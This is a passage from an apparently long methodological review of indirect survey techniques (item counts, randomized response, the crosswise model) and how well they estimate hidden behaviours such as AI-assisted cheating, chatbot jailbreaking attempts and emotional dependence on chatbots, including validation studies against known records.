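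These data also cannot show how much students underreport cheating. UCLA's survey included four questions about AI, but none asked students directly whether they had cheated, so there is no rate of direct admission to compare with the 9% estimate.

The survey did ask directly about some milder forms of the same behaviour. Pittsburgh's report includes figures for about 30,000 AI users at similar universities. Of these, 16% had used AI to draft responses to written assignments and 19% to draft a writing project or presentation. Both figures, which came from neutrally worded questions, are higher than the 9% from the item count, which asked indirectly but mentioned breaking the rules. Some instructors allow drafting with AI, and a student may rewrite a draft before submitting it, so these students weren't necessarily cheating.

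Chirikov calls his estimates conservative, partly because students "still had to recognize when their use was not allowed." He points out that policies differ between courses and that ordinary search engines and grammar tools now include AI. The statement covers only use that students know may not be allowed. A student who submits a chatbot's paragraph and sincerely believes her professor permits it should therefore not agree with the statement, though her university might still discipline her.

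A future survey could avoid this problem by describing the act and leaving the judgement to researchers. For example, the extra statement could be "I have submitted a paragraph written by AI without changing it." The researchers could also ask the short-list group directly, in the same words, and then compare the answers with each course's rules. The gap between the two methods would at least concern one clearly defined act.

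The levels in all three studies are already out of date, and Chirikov says his survey feels "from a past life already." In spring 2024, only 18% of students at Pittsburgh's peer universities used AI several times a week or more, far below the 84% weekly use that Henricksen and Gallagher found at one university two years later. If daily users still cheated at the rate Chirikov found, the overall rate would have risen because there are more of them. But many of the new daily users may be doing things that their courses now allow.

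## Randomized response and the crosswise model

Randomized response uses chance to hide a sensitive answer, rather than mixing it with harmless ones as an item count does. A spinner, coin or die decides how each respondent answers, and only the respondent sees the result, so a yes doesn't prove that the person did the sensitive thing. The researchers know the odds, so they can still estimate how many people in the sample did it.

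### Warner's spinner

Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), reasoned that people would cooperate more if their answers revealed less, even to the interviewer. Suppose researchers want to know how many people have used a chatbot to write scam messages. Each respondent spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. With probability p it points to the statement "I have used a chatbot to write a scam message", and otherwise to the opposite, "I have never used a chatbot to write a scam message". The respondent answers yes or no to whether the statement is true of them, without revealing which statement it was.

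Some of the yes answers come from people who did it and got the first statement, and they make up πp of the sample. The rest come from people who didn't do it and got the opposite statement. If λ is the share of respondents who say yes, then

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

The right-hand side multiplies out to 1 − p + π(2p − 1), and solving for π gives

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.75 and 290 of 1,000 people say yes, the estimate is (0.29 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 8%.

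A single yes is weak evidence that the respondent wrote a scam message. With these odds, someone who wrote one is three times as likely to say yes as someone who didn't, but far more people didn't, so only about 21% of the yes answers come from those who did. At p = 1 the spinner always points to the sensitive statement, so the method is a direct question. At p = 0.5 the answers carry no information, and the formula divides by zero.

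### Letting a coin say yes

Many people find it awkward to answer a statement that might be the negative of the one they expected. The forced-response version is simpler. As Jann (2009), in *Plagiarism in student papers*, sets it out, respondents toss a coin, answer the sensitive question truthfully if it lands heads, and say yes if it lands tails. Half the sample should therefore say yes automatically:

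estimated prevalence = (number of yes answers − n/2) / (n/2)

Suppose 540 of 1,000 people say yes. About 500 of them got tails, so the other 40 are admissions from the 500 people who got heads. The estimate is again 8%.

This version is weak because it protects only a yes, which may be due to the coin. A no can come only from someone who got heads and denies the behaviour, so anyone who wants to look innocent has a reason to say no regardless of the coin, even if they have nothing to hide. If 40 of the 500 people with tails refuse to say yes, the estimate falls from 8% to zero. If 50 refuse, it falls to −2%.

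Researchers can reduce the problem with a die. For example, a one can mean "say yes", a six "say no" and any other number "answer truthfully". Then a no doesn't completely clear anybody either. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (2026), a review of surveys about doping, describes another variant in which respondents who would get a forced answer instead respond to a statement that is obviously true or obviously false, so they can say yes without lying.

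### Pairing a jailbreak with a birthday

The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang (2008), in *Two new models for survey sampling with sensitive characteristic*, proposed, needs no coin or spinner. A survey of chatbot users might ask two questions together:

- Have you ever tried to make an AI chatbot produce something it had refused to produce?
- Was your mother born in January, February or March?

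Respondents say only whether their two answers are the same (both yes or both no) or different. Researchers don't know when a respondent's mother was born, but they know about a quarter of people have birthdays in those months.

Let p be that quarter. Respondents who tried to get round a refusal say "the same" if their mother was born between January and March, which gives πp of the sample. Those who never tried say "the same" if she wasn't, which gives (1 − π)(1 − p). The total is exactly the sum in Warner's design, so his formula applies with λ as the share who say "the same". Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann (2011), in *A New Alternative to the Randomized Response Technique*, likewise describe the two designs as formally identical. If 600 of 1,000 users say "the same", then

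π = (0.60 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.50 − 1) = 0.30

With the crosswise model, respondents don't have to toss a coin, roll a die or make a false confession, and neither answer is plainly the innocent one. The method can also be used in paper questionnaires. In 2009, Jann, Jerke and Krumpal compared it with direct questions about plagiarism in a classroom survey of 474 students in Zurich, Munich and Leipzig.

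An AI company may already have its users' dates of birth, so a harmless question about the respondent's own birthday may not protect their answer from the company. A mother's birthday is safer, though some people won't know it. The assumed share of mothers born in the chosen months also has to be accurate. If 5% of users had tried to get around a refusal, and 24% of all users' mothers were born in those months instead of the assumed 25%, the estimate would be 3.2%.

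### What the privacy costs

Randomization adds noise that researchers can't remove. For both Warner's design and the crosswise model, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

variance = λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²)

Without the term (2p − 1)², this would be the ordinary variance of a percentage. The term appears because the formula for π divides by 2p − 1, which magnifies any chance error in λ. When p is 0.75 or 0.25, the resulting error in π is twice the error in λ.

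In the jailbreaking example, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. Grosse and Ebert found that about a quarter of regular chatbot users admitted to trying to get round a refusal when asked directly. A crosswise estimate of 30% from 1,000 people would therefore be no real evidence that anyone had hidden an attempt. Researchers would have to ask about 3,600 people directly and another 3,600 with the crosswise model to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap.

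The table shows the trade for a behaviour that 5% of people have engaged in, assuming that everyone follows the instructions.

| Chance of facing the sensitive statement (p) | Chance that a yes came from someone who did it | Respondents needed for a standard error of one point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct question) | 100% | 475 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 1,900 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 4,900 |
| 0.75 | 14% | 8,000 |
| 0.7 | 11% | 13,600 |
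| 0.6 | 7% | 60,500 |

In a milder example, Warner calculated that for a trait shared by half the population, a survey with p = 0.75 needs about 400 people to match the precision of a direct survey of 100. The sample has to grow much more when the trait is at 5% because a direct survey measures a rare trait very precisely, while the spinner adds about the same noise whether the trait is rare or common.

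He argued that a noisy estimate can still be more accurate than a biased one. In one of his comparisons, 60% of people belong to a group, a tenth of its members deny it when asked directly, and the sample is 1,000. With p = 0.7, the average squared error of the randomized estimate is 40% of the direct question's. But he assumed that randomization makes everyone answer honestly, and he considered only groups that make up 50% or 60% of the population.

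For rarer behaviour the advantage can disappear. If 5% of people use a chatbot for fraud and half of them deny it when asked directly, a direct survey of 1,000 people would typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points, nearly all of it because of the false denials. Warner's design with p = 0.75 would typically be off by 2.8 points even if nobody lied. It becomes more accurate than the direct survey only when the sample exceeds about 1,240 people. Most AI surveys that ask about attachment or misuse are not much larger than that, and some are smaller.

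### What respondents make of it

These calculations assume that respondents understand the instructions, follow them and trust that their answers are protected. In an online experiment that Coutts and Jann published in 2011, more than 79% of respondents said they understood the instructions for randomized response, but fewer than 23% trusted the protection in every version tested. Clearer instructions alone probably wouldn't help much.

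Students seem to be less suspicious. Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann (2011), in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, assigned about 1,000 people to direct questions and about 1,000 to each of five indirect versions. Between 57% and 67% of those with randomized response thought it protected their answers, compared with 68% and 75% for two versions of the crosswise model. The least trusted version used a random wheel, and respondents to a web survey may reasonably wonder whether the website records where the wheel stops. Having respondents toss their own coin avoids that worry, but researchers can't tell whether they actually toss it.

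The indirect versions also took far longer. The median respondent spent between 149 and 190 seconds on the sensitive questions, compared with 43 seconds when asked directly. The share who abandoned the survey after reaching these questions rose from 1.6% to between 2.9% and 4%. This loss is small, but it could bias the estimates if people with stigmatized behavior to report are more likely to leave.

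Between 92% and 97% of the students thought they had complied with the instructions. That rate could still be too low, because in the coin example, disobedience by 8% of the people with tails wiped out the whole estimate. Those who disobeyed on purpose may not have admitted that either.

Respondents may disobey the randomized response instructions even if they trust the method. An honest person whose coin lands tails has to answer yes to a question about defrauding people, and may not want to. The crosswise model avoids this but has a subtler problem. With a birthday share of 25%, a jailbreaker is more likely to say "different" than "the same", and in the example above 56% of the people who said "different" were jailbreakers. A cautious respondent who works this out, or is just uneasy about the word "different", will say "the same" whatever the truth is.

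Bursztyn and colleagues recommend the strongest anonymity protections when people fear material consequences such as punishment. In theory, randomized response suits this purpose very well. Even if a company links each answer to an account, or a court demands the data, a yes doesn't prove that the user did anything. The protection weakens if the company asks the same user the same question every week and randomizes again each time, because the pattern of answers gradually reveals the user's true answer.

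### Catching people who break the rules

Researchers have extended these designs to detect rule-breaking. In a cheater-detection model, they split the sample at random and give the halves different odds of a forced yes, for example 25% and 75%. The model assumes that some people say no regardless of the device's result, and that everyone else follows the instructions.

Suppose that 25% of the first half and 65% of the second half say yes. People who follow the instructions and did what the question asks about say yes in either half, and people who break the rules always say no. The chance of a forced yes affects only the answers of people who follow the instructions and didn't do it. Raising that chance by 50 points produced 40 points more yes answers, so this group must be 80% of the sample. They account for 20 points of the first half's 25%, which leaves 5% who did it and admitted it. The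 remaining 15% of the sample broke the rules.

The model doesn't show what the 15% who broke the rules had done. If they were all innocent people who refused to give a false yes, the true prevalence is 5%. If they were all guilty, it is 20%. That range is wide, but a single figure that assumed everyone followed the instructions would hide the uncertainty. The range also depends on people breaking the rules equally often in both halves of the sample, which is doubtful because a yes reveals less where forced ones are common. Doping researchers have adopted the method. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* includes six studies that used forced response with cheater detection and three that used it without.

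The plain crosswise model has no check for bad answers. With a birthday share of 25%, any share of "the same" answers between 25% and 75% corresponds to a possible prevalence. The extended crosswise model adds a second random group whose harmless question has the opposite odds, such as whether the respondent's mother was born between April and December. If everyone follows the instructions, the shares answering "the same" in the two groups add up to 100%.

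For example, if 5% of people have jailbroken a chatbot, the shares answering "the same" in the two groups are 72.5% and 27.5%. If 10% of each group say "the same" regardless, the shares become 75.25% and 34.75%, which add up to 110%. The extra ten points are the share of people who ignored the question, and researchers can subtract them. This works only if everyone who ignores the question favours the same answer. People who answer at random leave the total at 100%, so the test does not detect them. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) and *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) deal with them separately, the latter by using questions about things that nobody has done.

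*The analysis of randomized response “ever” and “last year” questions* models the answers to both questions together. Someone who jailbroke a chatbot last year must also have done so at some point, so there are only three possible histories: never, only before last year, and last year. But two yes-or-no answers can combine in four ways, so the data contain one more piece of information than the model needs. Researchers can use it as another check on whether the answers fit the rules.

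A simulation study, *Robustness against lying of the confidence interval for a fraction of population* (2026), finds, more reassuringly, that the confidence level of crosswise intervals is robust to lies. However, the simulations treat boasting and shame as equally important, and the study reports its results as preliminary. Some people may well boast about jailbreaking, since it takes some skill, but hardly anyone would boast about being emotionally dependent on a chatbot, so lies on that question would mostly be denials.

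### Randomized response and AI use

Researchers have rarely used these methods to ask about AI. In *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, Reiter, Joerling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 498 students from three faculties at a large European university and used randomized response to estimate how many had cheated in exams with unauthorized AI tools. Exams are a good subject because students are more likely to know what counts as cheating in an exam than in coursework. But the sample is small for this technique. If 10% had cheated and the researchers had used a coin flip to randomize answers, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 1% to 19%, too wide to tell an isolated problem from a widespread one.

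Studies of hidden AI use among workers have used other methods. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used item counts to estimate how often people who take online surveys get help from AI. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* (2026) used an anonymous questionnaire that collected no names or email addresses. The 564 respondents were professionals in Türkiye recruited through LinkedIn, professional contacts and company networks, and they completed it in March and April 2026.

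Randomized response might be worth the trouble when surveying consultants. They could plausibly worry that their answers would get back to their employer, and hidden AI use at work may be common enough for the added noise to be tolerable. If 30% of 564 people hid their AI use, randomizing answers with a coin flip would raise the standard error from about two percentage points to four.

Comparable estimates for AI companionship or jailbreaking are harder to find, and may not exist. For the rarest behaviours, the method would be close to useless in an ordinary survey. If the true prevalence were 0.15%, as in OpenAI's estimate of heightened emotional attachment, Warner's design with p = 0.75 would have a standard error of 2.7 points in a sample of 1,000, about 18 times the prevalence itself. Reducing the error to 0.05 points would take about three million respondents. A large AI company could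 survey that many of its users, but if 1% of them always said no, the estimate would still be below zero.

*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes applying the mathematics of randomized response to watermarks, hidden statistical signals that mark text as AI-written. In principle, a university could then estimate what share of a batch of essays came from a chatbot without surveying students or learning which essays those were. The software would toss the coin, so students couldn't ignore the result. But the estimate would miss text from chatbots without the watermark, and it couldn't separate forbidden uses from permitted ones.

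## How indirect techniques did against known true answers

Item counts, randomized response and the crosswise model can correct figures on AI use only if they make people's answers more truthful, and most of the research supporting them doesn't test whether they do. Researchers usually ask one random group directly and another indirectly, and see which method gives the higher figure. Far fewer studies compare the answers with records of what respondents did, and their results are far less encouraging.

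### When a higher figure counts as a better one

Indirect techniques produce higher figures than direct questions on average. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, a 2005 meta-analysis by Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found that randomized response raised the reported prevalence of stigmatized behaviour by 11 percentage points. The meta-analysis mostly covered face-to-face interviews and paper questionnaires from 1965 to 2000, and its results varied widely. Höglinger and Jann report in *More is not always better* that randomized response did worse in newer online studies, where, with few exceptions, it gave about the same figures as direct questions or moved them in the wrong direction.

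Item counts show a similar average gain. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*, by Blair, Coppock and Moor, gathered 30 years of item-count studies, and Ehler and colleagues (2021) and Li and Van den Noortgate (2022) later published meta-analyses. All three found that item counts gave higher estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questions, on average. But the gain is far from universal. *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, by Kuhn and Vivyan, cites an earlier tally of 48 comparisons. The item count did significantly better in 63% of them, where "better" meant only a higher estimate.

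If people deny shameful behaviour, a technique that makes them more honest should raise the estimate. Researchers therefore take a higher estimate as a sign of more honesty, which they call the "more is better" assumption. But other things can raise the estimate too. Suppose 5% of people depend emotionally on a chatbot and half of them deny it when asked directly, so the direct question gives 2.5%. If an indirect technique then gives 5%, everyone who was hiding their dependence may have admitted it, or half of the dependent people may still be denying it while the technique wrongly counts 2.6% of those who aren't dependent.

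The two explanations give the same total, so even a perfect outside figure for the whole population couldn't distinguish them. *Pouring water into wine* (2019) raises this objection to the crosswise model, which is well regarded largely because it produces higher figures. *Handle with care*, which tests item counts and the crosswise model on academics, adds that the assumption may not hold when respondents disregard the rules.

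To separate the explanations, researchers need records of who did what. An indirect answer reveals little about any one person, so they split the sample by those records and calculate an estimate for each group. Among people who did the thing, the estimate should be 100%, and any shortfall is the false-negative rate. Among people who didn't, it should be zero, and any excess is the false-positive rate. Few studies have such records. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found only six that checked randomized response against individual records on sensitive topics, and Höglinger and Jann knew of five more by 2018.

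### Asking people who had certainly done it

The simplest test is to survey only people known to have engaged in the behavior and count how many admit it. In *A Comparison of Randomized Response, Computer-Assisted Self-Interview...*, van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues (2000) report such a test in the Netherlands, with people whom the authorities had already caught committing social security fraud. According to an earlier version of the study, the interviewers didn't know the respondents had been caught, so they couldn't treat them as known offenders.

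Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, interviewed 552 people in a German metropolitan area who had been convicted of minor offences. The table shows both results alongside three other tests that Bursztyn and colleagues collected.

| What every respondent had done | Admitted it when asked directly | Admitted it with randomized response |
|---|---|---|
| Committed social security fraud | 25% face to face, 19% on a computer | 43% and 49% (two versions) |
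| Received a criminal conviction | 58% | 60% |
| Received unemployment benefits | 87% | 85% |
| Driven drunk in the past year | 54% | 65% |
| Gone bankrupt in the past year | 71% | 100% |

The fraud study is the best evidence that randomized response can get people to admit things they would otherwise hide. Careless answers can't explain much of the gain. If the chance device forces yes and no equally often, people who answer at random will have an estimated fraud rate of 50%. Nearly three quarters of respondents would have had to answer at random to raise the figure from 25% to 43%. The gain is also too large to be due to chance, although each group had only about 100 people. Even so, about half of these known offenders still denied the fraud.

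The study of convicted offenders found practically no gain from randomized response. Its secondary results are odd. Experienced interviewers got more valid answers to direct questions but less valid ones with randomized response. Respondents' need for social approval also tended to affect their answers more with randomized response, which is supposed to reduce that effect. Perhaps experienced interviewers are good at putting people at ease, and the rules about dice or cards interfere with that.

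The drunk-driving and bankruptcy studies had only about 60 people in each group. For drunk driving, the 95% confidence interval around the randomized-response estimate is 37% to 93%, so the apparent gain of 11 points is very weak evidence of a real improvement.

A more basic weakness of these surveys is that they can't produce a false positive, so a technique that made everyone look guilty would get a perfect score. The 100% for bankruptcy is impressive only if the technique would have given a figure near zero for people who had never gone bankrupt, and the sample included none.

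### What happens to people who did nothing

Höglinger and Jann created a sample of cheaters and non-cheaters by giving people a chance to cheat. In November 2013 they recruited US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a survey that paid $1, with a possible $2 bonus from a dice game. In one version, players won if they rolled a six on a digital die, and the researchers recorded the roll. In the other, players privately predicted the roll and then reported whether they had been right. The researchers couldn't check individual predictions, but one in six should be right by luck. If 40% of players claimed to be right, about 23% of all players would have cheated.

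The researchers then asked the players whether they had reported their result honestly. They asked either directly, through the crosswise model, or through one of two forms of randomized response. They also asked about shoplifting, tax evasion and not voting, for which they had no records. The analysis covers 6,152 people.

The records of the dice games showed that the crosswise model wrongly classed 11% of the honest players in the prediction game as cheats, and 12% of those in the game of rolling a six. If the researchers had judged the techniques only by which gave the highest figure, the crosswise model would have easily come first. It gave the highest estimate for four of the five behaviours (counting the two games separately), and its estimate was significantly above the one from direct questioning for four of the five.

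The table gives these results alongside two studies of voting and one of tax evasion. Most of the figures come from the tables in Bursztyn and colleagues' review.

| Behaviour and method | True prevalence | Estimate | Doers missed | Others wrongly counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, prediction game: direct question | 24% | 2% | 90% | 0% |
| Cheating, prediction game: crosswise model | 27% | 15% | 72% | 11% |
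| Cheating, rolling a six: direct question | 4% | 4% | 29% | 1% |
| Cheating, rolling a six: crosswise model | 6% | 14% | 47% | 12% |
| Not voting, London: direct question | 13% | 10% | 27% | 2% |
| Not voting, London: item count | 13% | 14% | 43% | 8% |
| Not voting, New Zealand: direct question | 6% | 4% | 29% | 0% |
| Not voting, New Zealand: item count | 6% | 10% | 39% | 8% |
| Tax evasion, Uganda: direct question | 43% | 9% | 85% | 5% |
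| Tax evasion, Uganda: item count | 43% | 20% | 75% | 16% |
| Tax evasion, Uganda: randomized response | 43% | 30% | 65% | 27% |

In the prediction game, the crosswise estimate of 15% was much closer to the truth than the direct-question estimate of 2%. But about half of that 15% came from honest players, as did nearly four fifths of the crosswise estimate in the other game.

Errors that cancel out might not matter to someone who needs only the total, but how far they cancel depends on how common the behaviour is. The crosswise model had nearly the same false-positive rate in both games, yet its estimate was about 11 points too low in one and 8 points too high in the other. A researcher studying chatbot dependence wouldn't know which game their survey resembled.

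The two forms of randomized response mostly avoided false positives but hardly reduced denial. Players who had rolled the die on a recorded website seem to have been less honest with every indirect technique than with a direct question, although the differences could be due to chance. Höglinger and Jann suggest that these players admitted cheating when asked directly because they knew that someone could catch them in a lie. Indirect techniques remove that risk because nobody can trace an individual's answer. A chatbot company that surveys users whose logs it holds could see the same effect.

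### Voting and taxes

Kuhn and Vivyan tested item counts in two surveys after the 2017 general elections in New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They had answers from 3,455 New Zealanders, mostly by post, and from 3,189 Londoners online. Researchers checked the marked electoral rolls to see who had voted, and got a definite answer for almost all the New Zealanders and 2,595 of the Londoners.

The short list in each survey had four statements about the election, such as having discussed it with family. In London the researchers included some mildly disreputable behaviour, such as avoiding the leaders' debates, so that admitting to not voting would feel less awkward. Earlier work had suggested that this might help.

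The London item count put non-voting at 14%, close to the true 13% and higher than the direct question's figure. It met the usual standards for success only because two kinds of error offset each other. It missed 43% of the non-voters, more than the direct question did, and counted 8% of the voters as non-voters. These error rates are rough, because the confidence interval around the 14% runs from 6% to 22%, but the New Zealand survey found a very similar pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Further evidence from London suggested that some people gave a plausible number without really working through the list.

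*Lies in disguise* (Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent, 2025) compared Ugandan business owners' answers about their taxes with records from the two tax authorities that oversee businesses in Kampala, the capital. The researchers surveyed 1,460 firms in late 2023 and 1,923 a year later, usually speaking to the person who knew most about the firm's taxes. They read out a standard explanation of the tax rules, which should have reduced confusion about what counted as evasion.

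Judged by its estimate of the overall evasion rate, randomized response looks best by a wide margin. It estimated 30%, much closer to the true 43% than the direct question's 9%. It found more of the evaders, but it also classed 27% of the compliant firms as evaders. Overall it classified 57% of firms correctly, compared with 60% for the direct question and 59% for the item count. Assuming that every firm was compliant, without a survey, would also have classified 57% correctly.

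Bursztyn and colleagues define the false-positive rate for this study in two ways that give very different figures. A footnote describes it as the share of firms reporting evasion that had not in fact evaded tax. Their appendix describes it as the share of compliant firms that the method counts as evaders. Only the appendix's definition fits the results:

0.43 × 0.25 + 0.57 × 0.16 = 0.20

This is the item count's published estimate. Markhof and colleagues also define the rate as a share of compliant firms, and the table above uses that definition. Under the footnote's definition, the item count's rate would be about 46% instead of 16%. The review's text also gives 18% where its table gives 16%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

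The Ugandan study also tested the Bayesian truth serum, which promises rewards for answers that are more common than people predicted. It produced an estimate of 10% and classified 58% of firms correctly, so it did no better than asking directly.

Follow-up experiments suggest that the indirect techniques did badly for reasons that have little to do with shame. Making a task slightly more complicated led to many more errors, and asking about paying tax instead of not paying it changed how people answered. Interviewers also differed in how carefully they carried out the survey. Markhof and colleagues conclude that differences between methods were about ten times as large as the standard errors, so an ordinary margin of error greatly overstated how certain the estimates were.

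### When the technique puts people on their guard

False positives raise an estimate, but randomized response can also produce one that is far too low. In two experiments by Leslie John and colleagues (2018), it missed almost everyone who had cheated or lied. Participants in one experiment graded their own tests, and the researchers could tell who had cheated. Of those asked directly, 61% had cheated and 27% admitted it. Of those asked with randomized response, 55% had cheated, but the estimate was 3%.

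In the other experiment, about 23% of people had lied about where they were. The direct question gave an estimate of 19%, while randomized response gave an impossible −26%. If a coin flip required half the respondents to say yes, an estimate of −26% would mean that only 37% said yes, when the coin flip alone should have produced 50%. At least a quarter of the people required to say yes must have refused.

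Bursztyn and colleagues find it convincing that people became more guarded because the elaborate privacy protection made the question seem more sensitive. Asking chatbot users to toss a coin before answering a question about loneliness could easily make them wonder what was wrong with being lonely.

Some older tests found no advantage for randomized response over direct questioning. In a 1978 study by Lamb and Stem, 35% of the students asked with randomized response had actually failed a class, and the estimate was 36%. But direct questioning was just as accurate, and the students had little to hide. Tracy and Fox (1981) studied people with more to hide, comparing their reported arrests with their records. Those asked directly reported 57% of their true number of arrests on average, and those asked with randomized response reported 53%.

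### How random answers can look like honesty

Careless or confused answers do more harm to the crosswise model than the word "careless" suggests. Suppose that a share r of respondents choose between "the same" and "different" at random and that everyone else follows the instructions. As before, π is the true prevalence and p is the share of people whose harmless answer is yes. The share answering "the same" is then

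λ = (1 − r)(πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)) + r/2

The researchers don't know about the random answers, so they use the ordinary formula:

estimate = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

The expression πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) equals 1 − p + π(2p − 1). Substituting this, the numerator of the estimate becomes (2p − 1)((1 − r)π + r/2). The factor 2p − 1 cancels, leaving

estimate = (1 − r)π + r/2

People who answer at random look like a group in which half did the thing. This result doesn't depend on p, so choosing a different birthday question doesn't help.

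Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 people, 5% depend on a chatbot, a quarter have mothers born between January and March, and 10% answer at random. Of the 900 who follow the instructions, 72.5%, or about 652, say "the same". Another 50 say so at random. Together they make up about 70.25% of the sample, from which the formula estimates that 9.5% depend on a chatbot, nearly double the true rate.

If half of the dependent users deny it when asked directly, a direct question would give 2.5%. The crosswise figure of 9.5% is almost four times as high, but 4.5 points of it come from people who followed the instructions and 5 points from people who answered at random. Researchers who expected shame to hide many cases would naturally think they had found those cases. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure without revealing the problem.

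| True prevalence | Estimate if 5% answer at random | If 10% do | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| 25% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 74.0% |

Random answers always pull the estimate towards 50%. Most behaviour that people hide is much rarer than that, so the pull is nearly always upwards, which is also the direction researchers expect from greater honesty. The error is worst for the rarest behaviour. If 0.15% of people do something and a tenth of the sample answer at random, the estimate is about 34 times the true rate.

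Höglinger and Jann's results fit this account fairly well. The crosswise model would produce their false-positive rates of 11% and 12% if between 21% and 24% of players had answered at random. If cheats answered at random as often as everyone else, about 22% of the other cheats in the prediction game admitted cheating, compared with 10% when asked directly. So the crosswise model may have made some cheats more honest in that game, but random answers obscured the effect. In the game of rolling a six, the same calculation gives 54%, below the 71% who admitted cheating when asked directly.

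Careless answers can distort item counts too. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. The difference of 0.5 makes it look as though half of them did the sensitive thing, just as in the crosswise model. If they always give the highest number available, the difference is 1, and all of them appear to have done it. If they answer "2" to any list, the difference is zero, and none of them appear to have done it. Without knowing which habit is common, researchers can't tell whether an item count estimate is too high or too low.

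A simple way to look for such errors is to ask about something that hardly anybody has done, since any estimate well above zero must then consist mainly of false positives. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) did this in an online survey on organ donation and found that the most widely used version of the crosswise model produced too many false positives to ignore. Riambau and Ostwald (2020) tested item counts the same way by adding a statement that was true of nobody in the sample, and the estimates were still significantly above zero.

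People also miscount harmless items. Kramon and Weghorst (2019) gave respondents a list of harmless statements and also asked them about each one directly. In 60% of cases, their count didn't match their direct answers, and mismatches were more common among people who had trouble with numbers or reading.

### What defenders can say

In at least one test against a known result, indirect techniques were more accurate than a direct question. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) surveyed people about how they had voted in a referendum on an anti-abortion measure and compared the estimates with the official result. The direct question understated the vote that people were reluctant to admit. Randomized response gave higher estimates of that vote than either the direct question or the item count.

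This is better evidence than a higher figure with no benchmark. But an official vote count doesn't show how each respondent voted, so the study couldn't separate extra honesty from false positives. A referendum is also an easy test, because random answers barely change the estimate when the true share is near half. If 55% of people voted one way and 10% of the sample answered at random, the crosswise estimate would be 54.5%. The same share of random answers would nearly double an estimate of chatbot dependence if the true rate were 5%.

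Researchers who favour the techniques also point to the earlier meta-analyses. *Controlling social desirability bias* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2020) cites a comprehensive meta-analysis as confirming the usefulness of randomized response, then tests the extended crosswise model. That model can detect people who favour one answer, but not people who answer at random.

Many of the errors seem to come from confusion, so better instructions are an obvious remedy. Bursztyn and colleagues, citing Rosenfeld and colleagues, recommend practice rounds so that people can get used to the chance device before the real questions. Comprehension checks would identify people who haven't understood. Neither would necessarily have helped in John's experiments, where people were wary of the question and a longer explanation could have made them warier.

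Attention checks are of limited help. Li and Alvarez (2022) compared answers to a US survey after the November 2018 election with administrative records, and found that people who failed an attention check answered less accurately, whichever check was used. But removing these people isn't always the best choice, because attention may be related to the behaviour being measured. If people who use chatbots late at night are both more dependent and less attentive, removing inattentive respondents would remove some of the people the survey most needs to count. Höglinger and Jann still found false-positive rates of 11% and 12% after excluding the 3% who failed their screening question. They suspect confusion more than carelessness, because similar respondents made hardly any such errors when asked directly.

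Statistical corrections are more promising in principle. If r is known, the random-answer formula can run backwards:

π = (estimate − r/2) / (1 − r)

To find r, the share of respondents who answer at random, researchers can use the crosswise model to ask about something nobody has done. The estimate should be zero, so whatever they get is r/2. If they get 5%, then r is 10%, and an estimate of 9.5% for dependence is corrected to (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 5%.

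The correction makes the result noisier because both estimates contain chance error. With 1,000 people and the one-quarter birthday share used above, the standard error of the corrected figure is about 4.3 percentage points, nearly as large as the 5% figure. Reducing it to one point would take about 18,000 people. The correction also assumes that people are equally careless on both questions. Someone who doesn't take a question about an extremely rare disease seriously might pay close attention to one about a chatbot romance.

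For item counts, Blair, Chou and Imai (2019) modeled respondents who give a random number or always give the highest one. In their simulations, the simple difference between the two groups' average counts stayed fairly accurate despite such answers, and they still recommend it for estimating prevalence. But Kuhn and Vivyan's surveys imply at least twice as much careless answering as those simulations assumed.

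Researchers can also run a double list and see whether its two estimates agree. Chuang, Dupas and colleagues devised such checks, and a World Bank blog post says their paper "adds to the pessimism" about indirect methods. But agreement doesn't prove that the answers are true, and Markhof and colleagues found that the standard checks didn't reliably catch the errors in Uganda. They propose a statistical model that combines several methods and produces a wider, more realistic range of uncertainty, though this range can't show which method was right.

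Kuhn and Vivyan expect item counts to beat direct questions when the topic is more sensitive than voting or when more people have something to hide. This makes sense because a technique prone to false positives produces fewer of them when fewer people are innocent. The fraud study is the extreme case because everyone in it was guilty, so false positives were impossible.

The error rates from the London survey give a rough estimate of when an item count misclassifies fewer people than a direct question. Suppose an item count misses 43% of people who engage in a behaviour and wrongly counts 8% of those who don't, while a direct question wrongly counts nobody. If 90% of those who engage in the behaviour deny it when asked directly, the item count misclassifies fewer people only when the true prevalence is above about 15%. If 60% deny it, the threshold is 32%. Kuhn and Vivyan also expect respondents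 less educated than theirs to answer more carelessly, which would raise both thresholds.

At a true prevalence of 5%, the same item count would give an estimate of about 10.5%. That is slightly further from the truth than the 0% that a direct question would give if everyone who had engaged in the behavior denied it.

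## Chat logs set beside users' own answers

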